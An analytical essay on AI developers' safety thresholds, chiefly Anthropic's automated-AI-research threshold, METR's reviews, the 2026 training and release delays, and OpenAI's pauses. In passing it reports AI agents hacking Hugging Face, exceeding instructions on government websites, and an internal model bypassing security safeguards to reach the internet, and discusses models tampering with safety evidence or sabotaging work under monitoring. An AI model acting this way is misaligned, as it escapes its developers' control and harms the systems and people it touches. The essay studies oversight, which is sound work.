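Critics can point to a concession in nearly every major revision. In the 2024 policy, Anthropic dropped the buffer and the preset tests. In March 2025, less than two months before activating ASL-3, it withdrew its promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below. In May, the month of the activation, it narrowed the list of insiders whom ASL-3 security had to stop. A post published the day Opus 4 came out was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

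Anthropic originally promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 rewrite separates Anthropic's own plans from the stronger measures it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to those measures on its own, because a pause by one careful company might leave the least careful ones in the lead. The rewrite also lets Anthropic use marginal risk to justify going ahead, but it must then acknowledge the absolute risk and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body.

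Anthropic defends changing its rules by arguing that the early ones were more precise than the science behind them. This is persuasive for the 2024 changes. The company had tried to apply the sixfold buffer and found that it could not tell whether a model was inside it. A buffer that nobody can measure offers little protection and may give false comfort. The planning trial of Opus 4 later gave a result too imprecise to show which side of a numerical threshold the model was on.

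Avoiding false precision is a weaker defence for stating no margin at all. Drug regulators kept their safety factor of 10 even though nobody had derived it. Concern about false precision also doesn't explain the later changes. Anthropic defended the narrower list of insiders by arguing that attackers were more likely to get round the filters than to steal the model, and it ended the unconditional pause in response to competition.

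Anthropic has sometimes been more cautious than its rules required. It prepared the ASL-3 protections before it needed them, and it restricted Fable 5's use in biology without declaring that the model had crossed the second threshold. Mowshowitz has come to take such policies seriously but not literally, expecting a leading developer to respond to an obviously dangerous model whether or not it meets the written definition, and to rewrite the definition if a seemingly harmless model meets it. Mowshowitz would still like companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case should not count, because a company in a hurry to release a model will always find reasons not to count it.

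Outsiders have little to check when the company can reinterpret its own threshold, so independent review matters more. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, but it had not done so by the time the August report came out.

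## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Outsiders have looked more closely at another Anthropic threshold, for AI that can do AI research. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a share prospectus that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In a document dated one day earlier, it had said that its newest model fell short.

### Why faster AI research is a hazard

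The danger in using AI models to design better ones comes from speed rather than direct harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) warned that rapid automated research in any technical field could upset the balance of power within and between nations, even with people in control. If the AI systems doing the research had dangerous goals of their own, they could start a catastrophe. AI research gets special attention because faster progress there would make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner.

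Safeguards may not speed up when AI progress does. Suppose a developer needs a year to build protection against a new ability that its models will have in 18 months. It has six months to spare. If the pace of progress doubles, the models will have the ability in nine months, three months before the protection is ready.

People may also understand less of the work as AI does more of it. Anthropic told investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes", according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that compares successive versions of the prospectus. Anthropic says in its policy that, by that stage, AI systems might produce much of the evidence about their own safety and be able to tamper with it.

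### Two routes across the threshold

Under the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration".

The second route has three conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Second, it must be plausible that automation, as opposed to more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Third, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

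Doubling the rate is a bigger change than it sounds, because progress multiplies. In Anthropic's example, a developer uses three times as much computing power each year and also makes its methods three times as efficient:

normal year = 3 × 3 = 9-fold progress

double the rate = two normal years in one = 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress

A company that went from 9-fold to 18-fold progress would be moving only about 1.3 times as fast.

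Anthropic adds that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Researchers improve the methods, but they don't make the supply of computing power grow any faster. They also need computing power to test their ideas, so a team that thinks twice as fast still has to wait for its experiments. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, uses a simple economic model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. The rate at which methods improve then grows with the square root of researchers' speed. Applied to Anthropic's example, this gives:

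| Researchers' speed | Yearly gain from computing power | Yearly gain from better methods | Total | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold | 1.0 |
| 2 times | 3-fold | 4.7-fold | 14-fold | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 3-fold | 9-fold | 27-fold | 1.5 |
| 9 times | 3-fold | 27-fold | 81-fold | 2.0 |

So AI would have to make every researcher nine times as fast to double the rate of progress. Cotra's own range is four to nine times at the start, and perhaps ten times by now, because faster researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra stresses that this is very uncertain, and the square root is an untested assumption.

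Most of what Anthropic has published about its own acceleration concerns productivity, so it bears on the threshold only indirectly. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day as a few years earlier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain because it ignores quality. Kwa (2026), also at METR but giving a personal opinion, calculated that coding tools alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, if the code was as good as before. Earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had judged it very unlikely that Anthropic's staff were working four times as fast as before. Even if they were, progress would be only 1.5 times as fast as before, according to the table.

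### How the test changed

In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic split an earlier AI research threshold into two levels to clarify which abilities would call for protection beyond ASL-3. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher. It reached the upper level if it could cause a dramatic acceleration, defined as two years of progress at the average 2018–2024 rate in one year. Anthropic estimated that rate at about 35-fold a year, so the upper level meant roughly 1,000-fold progress in a year.

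Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times between April and July. By July, the test had changed from replacing one junior employee to replacing the entire research staff, and the baseline had changed from 2018–2024 to progress made without significant help from AI. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since February.

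Anthropic says it concentrates on AI research, and leaves fields such as energy and robotics for later, because AI research suits the strengths of current systems and is easier to assess. As with its other thresholds, it does not specify in advance which tests would show that a model has reached this one. It also says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter requirements, may be sensible. The entry-level test was one of these. Without it, even if a model could do the work of many junior researchers, the policy would require nothing new until overall progress had doubled.

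### From a staff survey to a factor of 1.97

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low", judging that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate research fully. Its models had outgrown most of the tests meant to measure this, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding software.

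METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the rating but found the evidence for it inadequate. The most reassuring answer in Anthropic's employee survey was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would all have chosen it. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use their answers to rule the higher safety level in or out.

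Five of the 16 participants had at first given less reassuring answers. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but following up only on the worrying answers can only make the result more reassuring. METR also knew from its own experiments with software developers that people are poor at judging how much AI helps them.

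A more basic objection to the test was that progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI ran all the experiments, wrote all the code and analysed all the results while people only chose the direction. The February report had not addressed this possibility.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the rating because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. This is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but the months of public use came after the release, so they could not have supported Anthropic's decision to release the model.

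Testing the models directly became harder over the summer. When METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5 in June, it concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but they were too easy to show the limits of the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

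Attention shifted to the second route. In the August report, Anthropic estimated that AI progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2", which did not meet the threshold. Anthropic said it was less confident of this than before, SiliconANGLE reported. It was fairly confident that its models had not caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought they had since become a key reason the faster pace continued.

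Anthropic's private version was less reassuring. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. The models could have crossed the threshold and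 still posed a low risk, because METR treats the threshold as an early warning that dangers may soon arrive faster.

"Less than a factor of 2" accurately described 1.97, but readers could not tell from the phrase whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.3. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The distinction matters because the threshold is exactly 2, and nobody can measure the acceleration anywhere near precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.03.

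METR published a wider study on the same day, after spending eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

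| Estimated acceleration | Basis |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Public version of Anthropic's August report |
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from the private version |
| About 2, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 | METR's wider study, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks |
| 1.4 | The same study, with other developers' models included |

Anthropic's later estimates fall within this range. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites figures from the documents that accompany new models of at least 1.5 for one model in September, about 1.7 for another, and about 1.9 after adding recent internal models. Someone who saw only the released models could still believe that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

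### The filings of November 2026

Anthropic first filed its prospectus on 26 October, warning that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In its 2 November amendment, it admitted that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its 10 November amendment, it said it had determined that "we have met this threshold" and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

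Anthropic based the determination on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Under its policy, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it either observes or expects a doubling. The determination was therefore compatible with its statement, in the 9 November document published with Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Anthropic called that assessment uncertain, and said the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers.

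Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anyone who followed the policy through Anthropic's safety publications would have missed that the company had crossed one of its most important thresholds.

Cotra had reached the same conclusion four days before Anthropic did, by comparing METR's public study with the policy. Cotra had not seen the unredacted version, so the public evidence alone was enough to make it look likely that the threshold had been crossed. It did not prove this, because the policy's definition depends on what would have happened without AI.

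### What the crossing triggers

Anthropic has tied several pieces of work to the threshold. It plans to fund ambitious security projects that might protect it against the best-resourced attackers. It will aim for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records all critical AI development and uses AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It will test its models systematically for dangerous goals. It also wants its own staff to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders it pays to look for them.

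Nothing on this list requires Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends that a developer at this threshold make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that no insider, including the chief executive, could do so. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting these standards alone.

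The policy promises a delay under certain conditions. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back development and release until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. These conditions were probably not met in November, because OpenAI's best model was level with Anthropic's on some rankings. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic would otherwise slow down or pause only if its closest rivals did so too, in a way that others could verify. The delays and waiting periods of late 2026 therefore did not follow automatically from the threshold.

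It is less clear whether the crossing obliges Anthropic to get an external review. In the summary of its plans, Anthropic says that its reports at this threshold will be subject to one. The detailed rule is narrower and applies only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that itself crosses the AI research threshold. In November it said that it had met the threshold as a company but that Mythos 5.2 had not. If no other model in a report has crossed the threshold, the rule, read literally, does not yet apply. Anthropic could remove the doubt by commissioning the review anyway.

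### Measuring acceleration after it has happened

The August report and METR's study both relied heavily on benchmark scores. A model's scores show how productive the research behind it was, but only after the research is finished. Anthropic warned investors that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators".

In a hypothetical case, a company finishes a new model every four months and needs three models to tell a lasting trend from a lucky result. If the pace of progress then doubles, the company will take a year to recognise the change. By then its models will have made two years' worth of progress at the old pace, so the safeguards it planned for the second year will already be late.

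Review adds to the delay. METR's opinion on the models of 15 July came out on 5 November, nearly four months later. A careful review of AI research can produce its results too late, as the blood tests did in the TGN1412 trial, and each month of delay matters more as progress speeds up.

The word "expect" in Anthropic's threshold lets the company declare a crossing based on a forecast, before the scores confirm it, as it did in November. In its review of the February report, METR had recommended other early signals, such as how efficiently the company's methods use computing power and how much it spends on different parts of research. These would help, but a forecast can also be wrong. Mowshowitz points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

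A forecast is also hard for outsiders to check. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts for future models, but Anthropic did not let METR publish them.

### A baseline that nobody can observe

To say that AI has doubled the pace of progress, Anthropic has to know how fast progress would have been without AI, which it cannot observe. Drug trials solve this problem with a placebo group, but no leading developer will make its researchers work without AI for a year.

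Past progress is an imperfect substitute for the rate of progress without AI. METR's baseline includes much of 2025, when Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI. If that help mattered, the rate without AI was lower than the baseline, and the acceleration due to AI is larger than it looks. But Anthropic believes that progress had already sped up in 2025 for other reasons. If those reasons still apply, progress would now be faster than the baseline even without AI, and the acceleration due to AI is smaller than it looks.

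METR's own estimates show how much this could matter. Suppose that progress is now twice as fast as before and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would then be 1.2 times the old rate, and:

acceleration compared with no AI = 2.0 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67

The policy sets the threshold at double the rate of progress that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. By that measure, progress would have to reach 2.4 times the old rate. So two people could accept all of METR's figures and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

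Other causes are also hard to rule out. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview's unusual jump in ability might have come from training a larger model with more computing power, in which case progress could slow down again. It also said Anthropic might have tuned the model to do well on its internal benchmarks. METR's study is evidence against the first explanation, since it looked at training compute directly. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the recent acceleration, so readers can't check that judgement.

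The benchmarks are also biased because they consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. AI tends to improve fastest on tasks that a computer can grade, so a doubling on these benchmarks may overstate progress on work without clear answers.

The November determination could still be right. An acceleration of either 1.4 or 2.9 would be important, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year. But the uncertainty is much wider than the gap between the August and November statements, so when Anthropic announces a crossing depends at least as much on its judgement as on its measurements.

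### Writing, revising and judging one's own test

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. So the same two people can say whether the company has crossed a threshold and propose changing it.

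They have reasons to favor either conclusion. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company and some existing shareholders planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or roughly $60 billion worth. Investors might welcome news that Anthropic's research was accelerating but dislike the prospect of delays or new laws. The Trust offers some protection because its members have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of the board.

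The clearest statement about the threshold appeared in a prospectus. Securities law may help explain why, though Anthropic has not said so. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks being sued, whereas nobody can sue Anthropic simply for stretching the wording of a voluntary policy.

METR has provided most of the outside scrutiny, on terms that have changed over the year:

| METR's work | Anthropic's control over the text | What Anthropic removed |
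|---|---|---|
| Review of the February report's section on automated research | Could redact it or veto publication | Nothing |
| Summary of tests on Mythos 5.1, September | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final text | Not stated |
| Review of the August report's section on misaligned models, October | Could redact it or veto publication | Nothing |
| Study of acceleration and review of the August report's section on automated research, November | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its study |

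Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report and expected different terms in future. Access was far better for the November study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says that Anthropic let METR freely share its own main conclusions about risk.

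The heavy redactions may reflect what METR saw rather than greater secrecy at Anthropic. METR had seen little in the earlier reviews that would have helped a competitor. This time it saw details of how Anthropic trains its models, and Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If faster AI research is the hazard, Anthropic had a safety reason as well as a commercial one to redact those details, though the same safety reason would justify hiding almost any evidence about this threshold.

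Brinsa argues that the public received the verdict late and without the evidence. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the study, but wants Congress to demand the full version. METR's complaints are narrower and probably more useful to Anthropic. It wants Anthropic to ask more people, let them give a probability below 1%, and report an estimate of 1.97 as "roughly two".

Anthropic agrees with part of the criticism. It says in its policy that outside bodies should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. For now, it describes external review as an experiment, because there are no established organisations or procedures for this kind of work. It already bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. Reviewers should also not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar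 companies for their income and reputation.

Anthropic can also cite the outcome in its defence. It declared that it had met the threshold one day after saying that its newest model had not, and when most of the researchers who had studied the July models doubted that those models had crossed it. A company that only wanted to avoid its own rules could have waited for better data. But the declaration did not require Anthropic to stop anything, so it provides little evidence of how the company would judge a threshold that did. An outsider could not check even this judgement without the forecasts behind it, which Anthropic redacted.

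## Holding models back: GPT-2 in 2019 and the delays of 2026

AI developers held models back before any of them had a written threshold. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, helped develop GPT-2 while at OpenAI, according to an introduction at CFR, an American foreign policy think tank.

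### GPT-2's four stages

OpenAI released larger versions over the next nine months. The usual measure of size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the text from the three larger versions was:

| Released | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | – |
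| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI said that the small gap between the two largest versions made it more willing to release the last one. It was arguing from marginal risk, using its own previous release as the baseline. A developer can make this argument for every release if each step is small enough, even when the steps add up to a large increase in risk.

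OpenAI also looked for misuse and found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had used it that way. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that they could retrain GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI considered it too unreliable to use alone. Nobody reported the feared surge in fake news after the full release, so OpenAI had probably overestimated the danger of this model, though some misuse may have gone unnoticed.

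Other developers only partly followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face and a group at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also adopted staged releases. But by August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and that month two graduate students from Brown University published a full-sized copy, made with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI's restraint therefore kept a model of this size from the public for about six months. In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and let people use it remotely, so that it could cut off anyone who misused it.

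### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered it to about a dozen partner companies and roughly 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* that the launch was prompted by the discovery that models could hack devices and steal money. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such abilities, described the discovery.

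The aim was to give defenders a head start before attackers had a similar model. OpenAI had first released a weaker version of GPT-2 to everyone, whereas Anthropic gave its strong model to a few users. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less capable model before releasing one similar to the strong model to the public. It did so within three months, when it launched Fable 5.

A head start of that length helps only if software makers fix the flaws, their customers install the fixes in time, and the restriction holds. In April, a few contractors used Mythos Preview without authorisation for about two weeks.

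### The delays of November 2026

Project Glasswing restricted who could use a finished model. By September, Amodei was calling on the industry to slow improvements in new models' capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) gives his two reasons: models were increasingly able to build their successors, and there had been a string of safety incidents, some of them at Anthropic.

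On 30 November, twenty days after Anthropic told investors that it had crossed its AI research threshold, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a law and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. The company had adopted three delays:

- **Training.** It postponed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
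- **Release.** It paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers get better at detecting misuse.
- **Use in research.** For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026) reports that safety and security researchers can use a new model during the 14 days, and that Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Existing models stay on sale. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic had delayed full internal use of one frontier model.

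Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic delayed training to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment", according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Alignment means making a model's behaviour match what people intend. Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to safety projects, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

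### Where the durations came from

Amodei defended the six-week delay by comparing it with the gaps between competitors. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he called the delay "substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six months to a year. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. This comparison shows how much of a lead Anthropic might lose, not how much time the safety work needs. However, Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied in January. The 18,000 fixes are some evidence that it used the time well, though weak evidence without knowing how serious the problems were.

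The release pause is the only one of the three delays with no set length, because it depends on the classifiers. Basing a delay on the classifiers is better than basing it on a date, provided that Anthropic decides beforehand how good they must be, as it did in 2025 with its target for publicly known jailbreaks.

Anthropic seems to have based the 14 days on what it was prepared to do alone. Amodei suggested "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" for the law, with a government agency free to lengthen the wait. He argued that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

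Forecasters quickly estimated how much time these measures would gain. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how the measures would affect when superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives.

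| Measure | Estimated effect | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later | Gould and Bostock |
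| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later | Lifland |

Because they share a model, the two sets of estimates don't confirm each other, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. Lifland also thinks the estimate for the training delay is slightly too low. But there is a simple reason to expect small effects. Anthropic's researchers don't stop during a wait. They carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse:

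time lost = wait × (1 − research speed with old model ÷ research speed with new model)

If a new model makes research 30% faster than its predecessor did, a 14-day wait delays research by 14 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.3), or about three days. If it makes research three times as fast, the delay is about nine days. So a waiting period has little effect on steady progress but more on a sudden jump, when people most need time to find out what they have built.

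Similarly, the six-week training delay has so little effect in Lifland's model because research into better methods continues during the delay. Even so, a customer may get the next model six weeks later.

### What Anthropic could learn in 14 days

A wait can also be useful without slowing progress much, if it reveals something that changes the decision to use the model. In drug trials, a gap between volunteers protects people only if harm appears before the next dose. For an AI model, the equivalent is the time it takes to find a problem and act on it. Most of the checks that Anthropic relies on take longer than two weeks:

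| Check | Time |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 14 days |
| Publishing an analysis after finding that an internal model poses much greater risks | Up to 30 days |
| External comment on a Risk Report | 30 days requested |
| METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic | 77 days |
| METR's verdict on the models of 15 July | 113 days |

The two 30-day periods come from the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic adopted in July. A 60-day wait would have been long enough for either period, but not for METR's study. A 90-day wait would have covered the study too.

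In 14 days Anthropic can run its automated tests, let its staff try to provoke bad behaviour, and watch the model do real safety and security work. That should be enough to catch a common, visible problem. If staff supervised 100,000 tasks in that time and saw no sabotage, they could be 95% confident that the model sabotages fewer than about three in 100,000 such tasks. But this holds only if they would have recognised sabotage, and if the model behaves the same way when it works on its own successor. Nobody will have seen it do that work, because the wait rules it out.

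A result also has to affect what the developer does. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment, which sets the number of days but includes no rule for which findings would extend them. European regulators ask drug developers to write such rules before a trial begins. Without one, a team that finds something ambiguous on day 13 has to argue for an exception while its colleagues wait to use the model.

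### A promise to delay while ahead

The November delays went beyond Anthropic's policy, whose own promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can strongly argue that the catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
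| Every competitor with such a model can show that its risk is contained | Match them, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Try to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first promise limits the delay to the length of the lead:

promised delay = the shorter of (time needed to contain the risk, time until the lead is gone)

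If containing the risk takes eight months and Anthropic's lead lasts three, it can go ahead after three months with most of the work undone. The reason is the one it gave for ending its unconditional pause, which is that if a careful company stops, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. By this argument, once a rival has a similar model, waiting longer removes Anthropic from the front without protecting the world from such models.

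The argument is sound if the rival would go ahead regardless. It is weaker if the rival is using the same argument, since each company may then be treating the other's progress as fixed. The clause also requires Anthropic to know what its competitors are about to build, and Anthropic admits that it often won't. Clear evidence that nobody else is close will be rare when companies keep their best models secret, so the promise may seldom apply even when Anthropic leads.

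Anthropic has made no promise about the case in which several companies are equally advanced and none can show that its models are safe. That was arguably the situation in November 2026. Anthropic says it may still pause in such cases and would strongly consider doing so, which leaves the decision to its managers at the time.

### The harm limits in Anthropic's draft bill

A law could bind all the leading developers at once. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) says the harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping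 its developer's control. The limits mirrored those in California's AI laws.

TechSpot joked that the bill apparently allowed $999 million in damage and 49 deaths. Any limit is open to this objection, and the bill's limits were far lower than the thousands of deaths in Anthropic's 2023 definition of a catastrophe. A more serious weakness is that the bill specified how severe the harm had to be but not how likely. "Foreseeable and imminent" could mean a 1% chance or a 90% chance. A model that mainly speeds up AI research might never qualify, because the harm would come later and from its successors.

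Safety advocates objected mostly to the procedure. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block a model, and that no other agency could have suspended one. The bill also set no licensing standards for the evaluators who would check the companies. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode was "viscerally angry". Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July.

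Anthropic said the bill reflected proposals it had been making since June, but promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws. Amodei's November essay went further than that:

| | Draft bill, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Imminent harm above the limits | "Unacceptable risk to the public" |
| Who decides | A federal court | The government, through a defined administrative process |
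| Who tests models | Registered evaluators, with no licence | Government agencies or licensed third parties |
| State laws | Overrides some | States may go further in most areas |

The timing suggests that the backlash had some effect. The change also replaced the numerical limits from October with the word "unacceptable", which covers more dangers, but someone would still have to say how much risk is unacceptable.

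### OpenAI's pauses and proposals

OpenAI's delays in 2026 followed incidents involving its own models. It first halted development in July, after its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI paused the training of its latest models in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, gives a different reason for the September pause, saying that an internal model had bypassed security safeguards to access the internet without permission.

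OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to pause again in future. Pausing after an incident has one advantage over Anthropic's approach, because engineers know what to fix, but the pause comes too late to prevent that incident. OpenAI was still reviewing the summer's events in late September, which also suggests that a 14-day wait might catch little.

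On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on these limits, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

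In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, education researcher Downes (2026) quotes their phrase "evolving limits" and calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a little unfair, because a rule that demands safeguards before each step can stop a company even if the final limit keeps moving. Whether it does depends on the measure, though. Downes says OpenAI refers to perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10. A lower figure usually means a more capable model, but perplexity, like computing power, doesn't show what harm people could do with the model.

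### Are the delays too small to matter?

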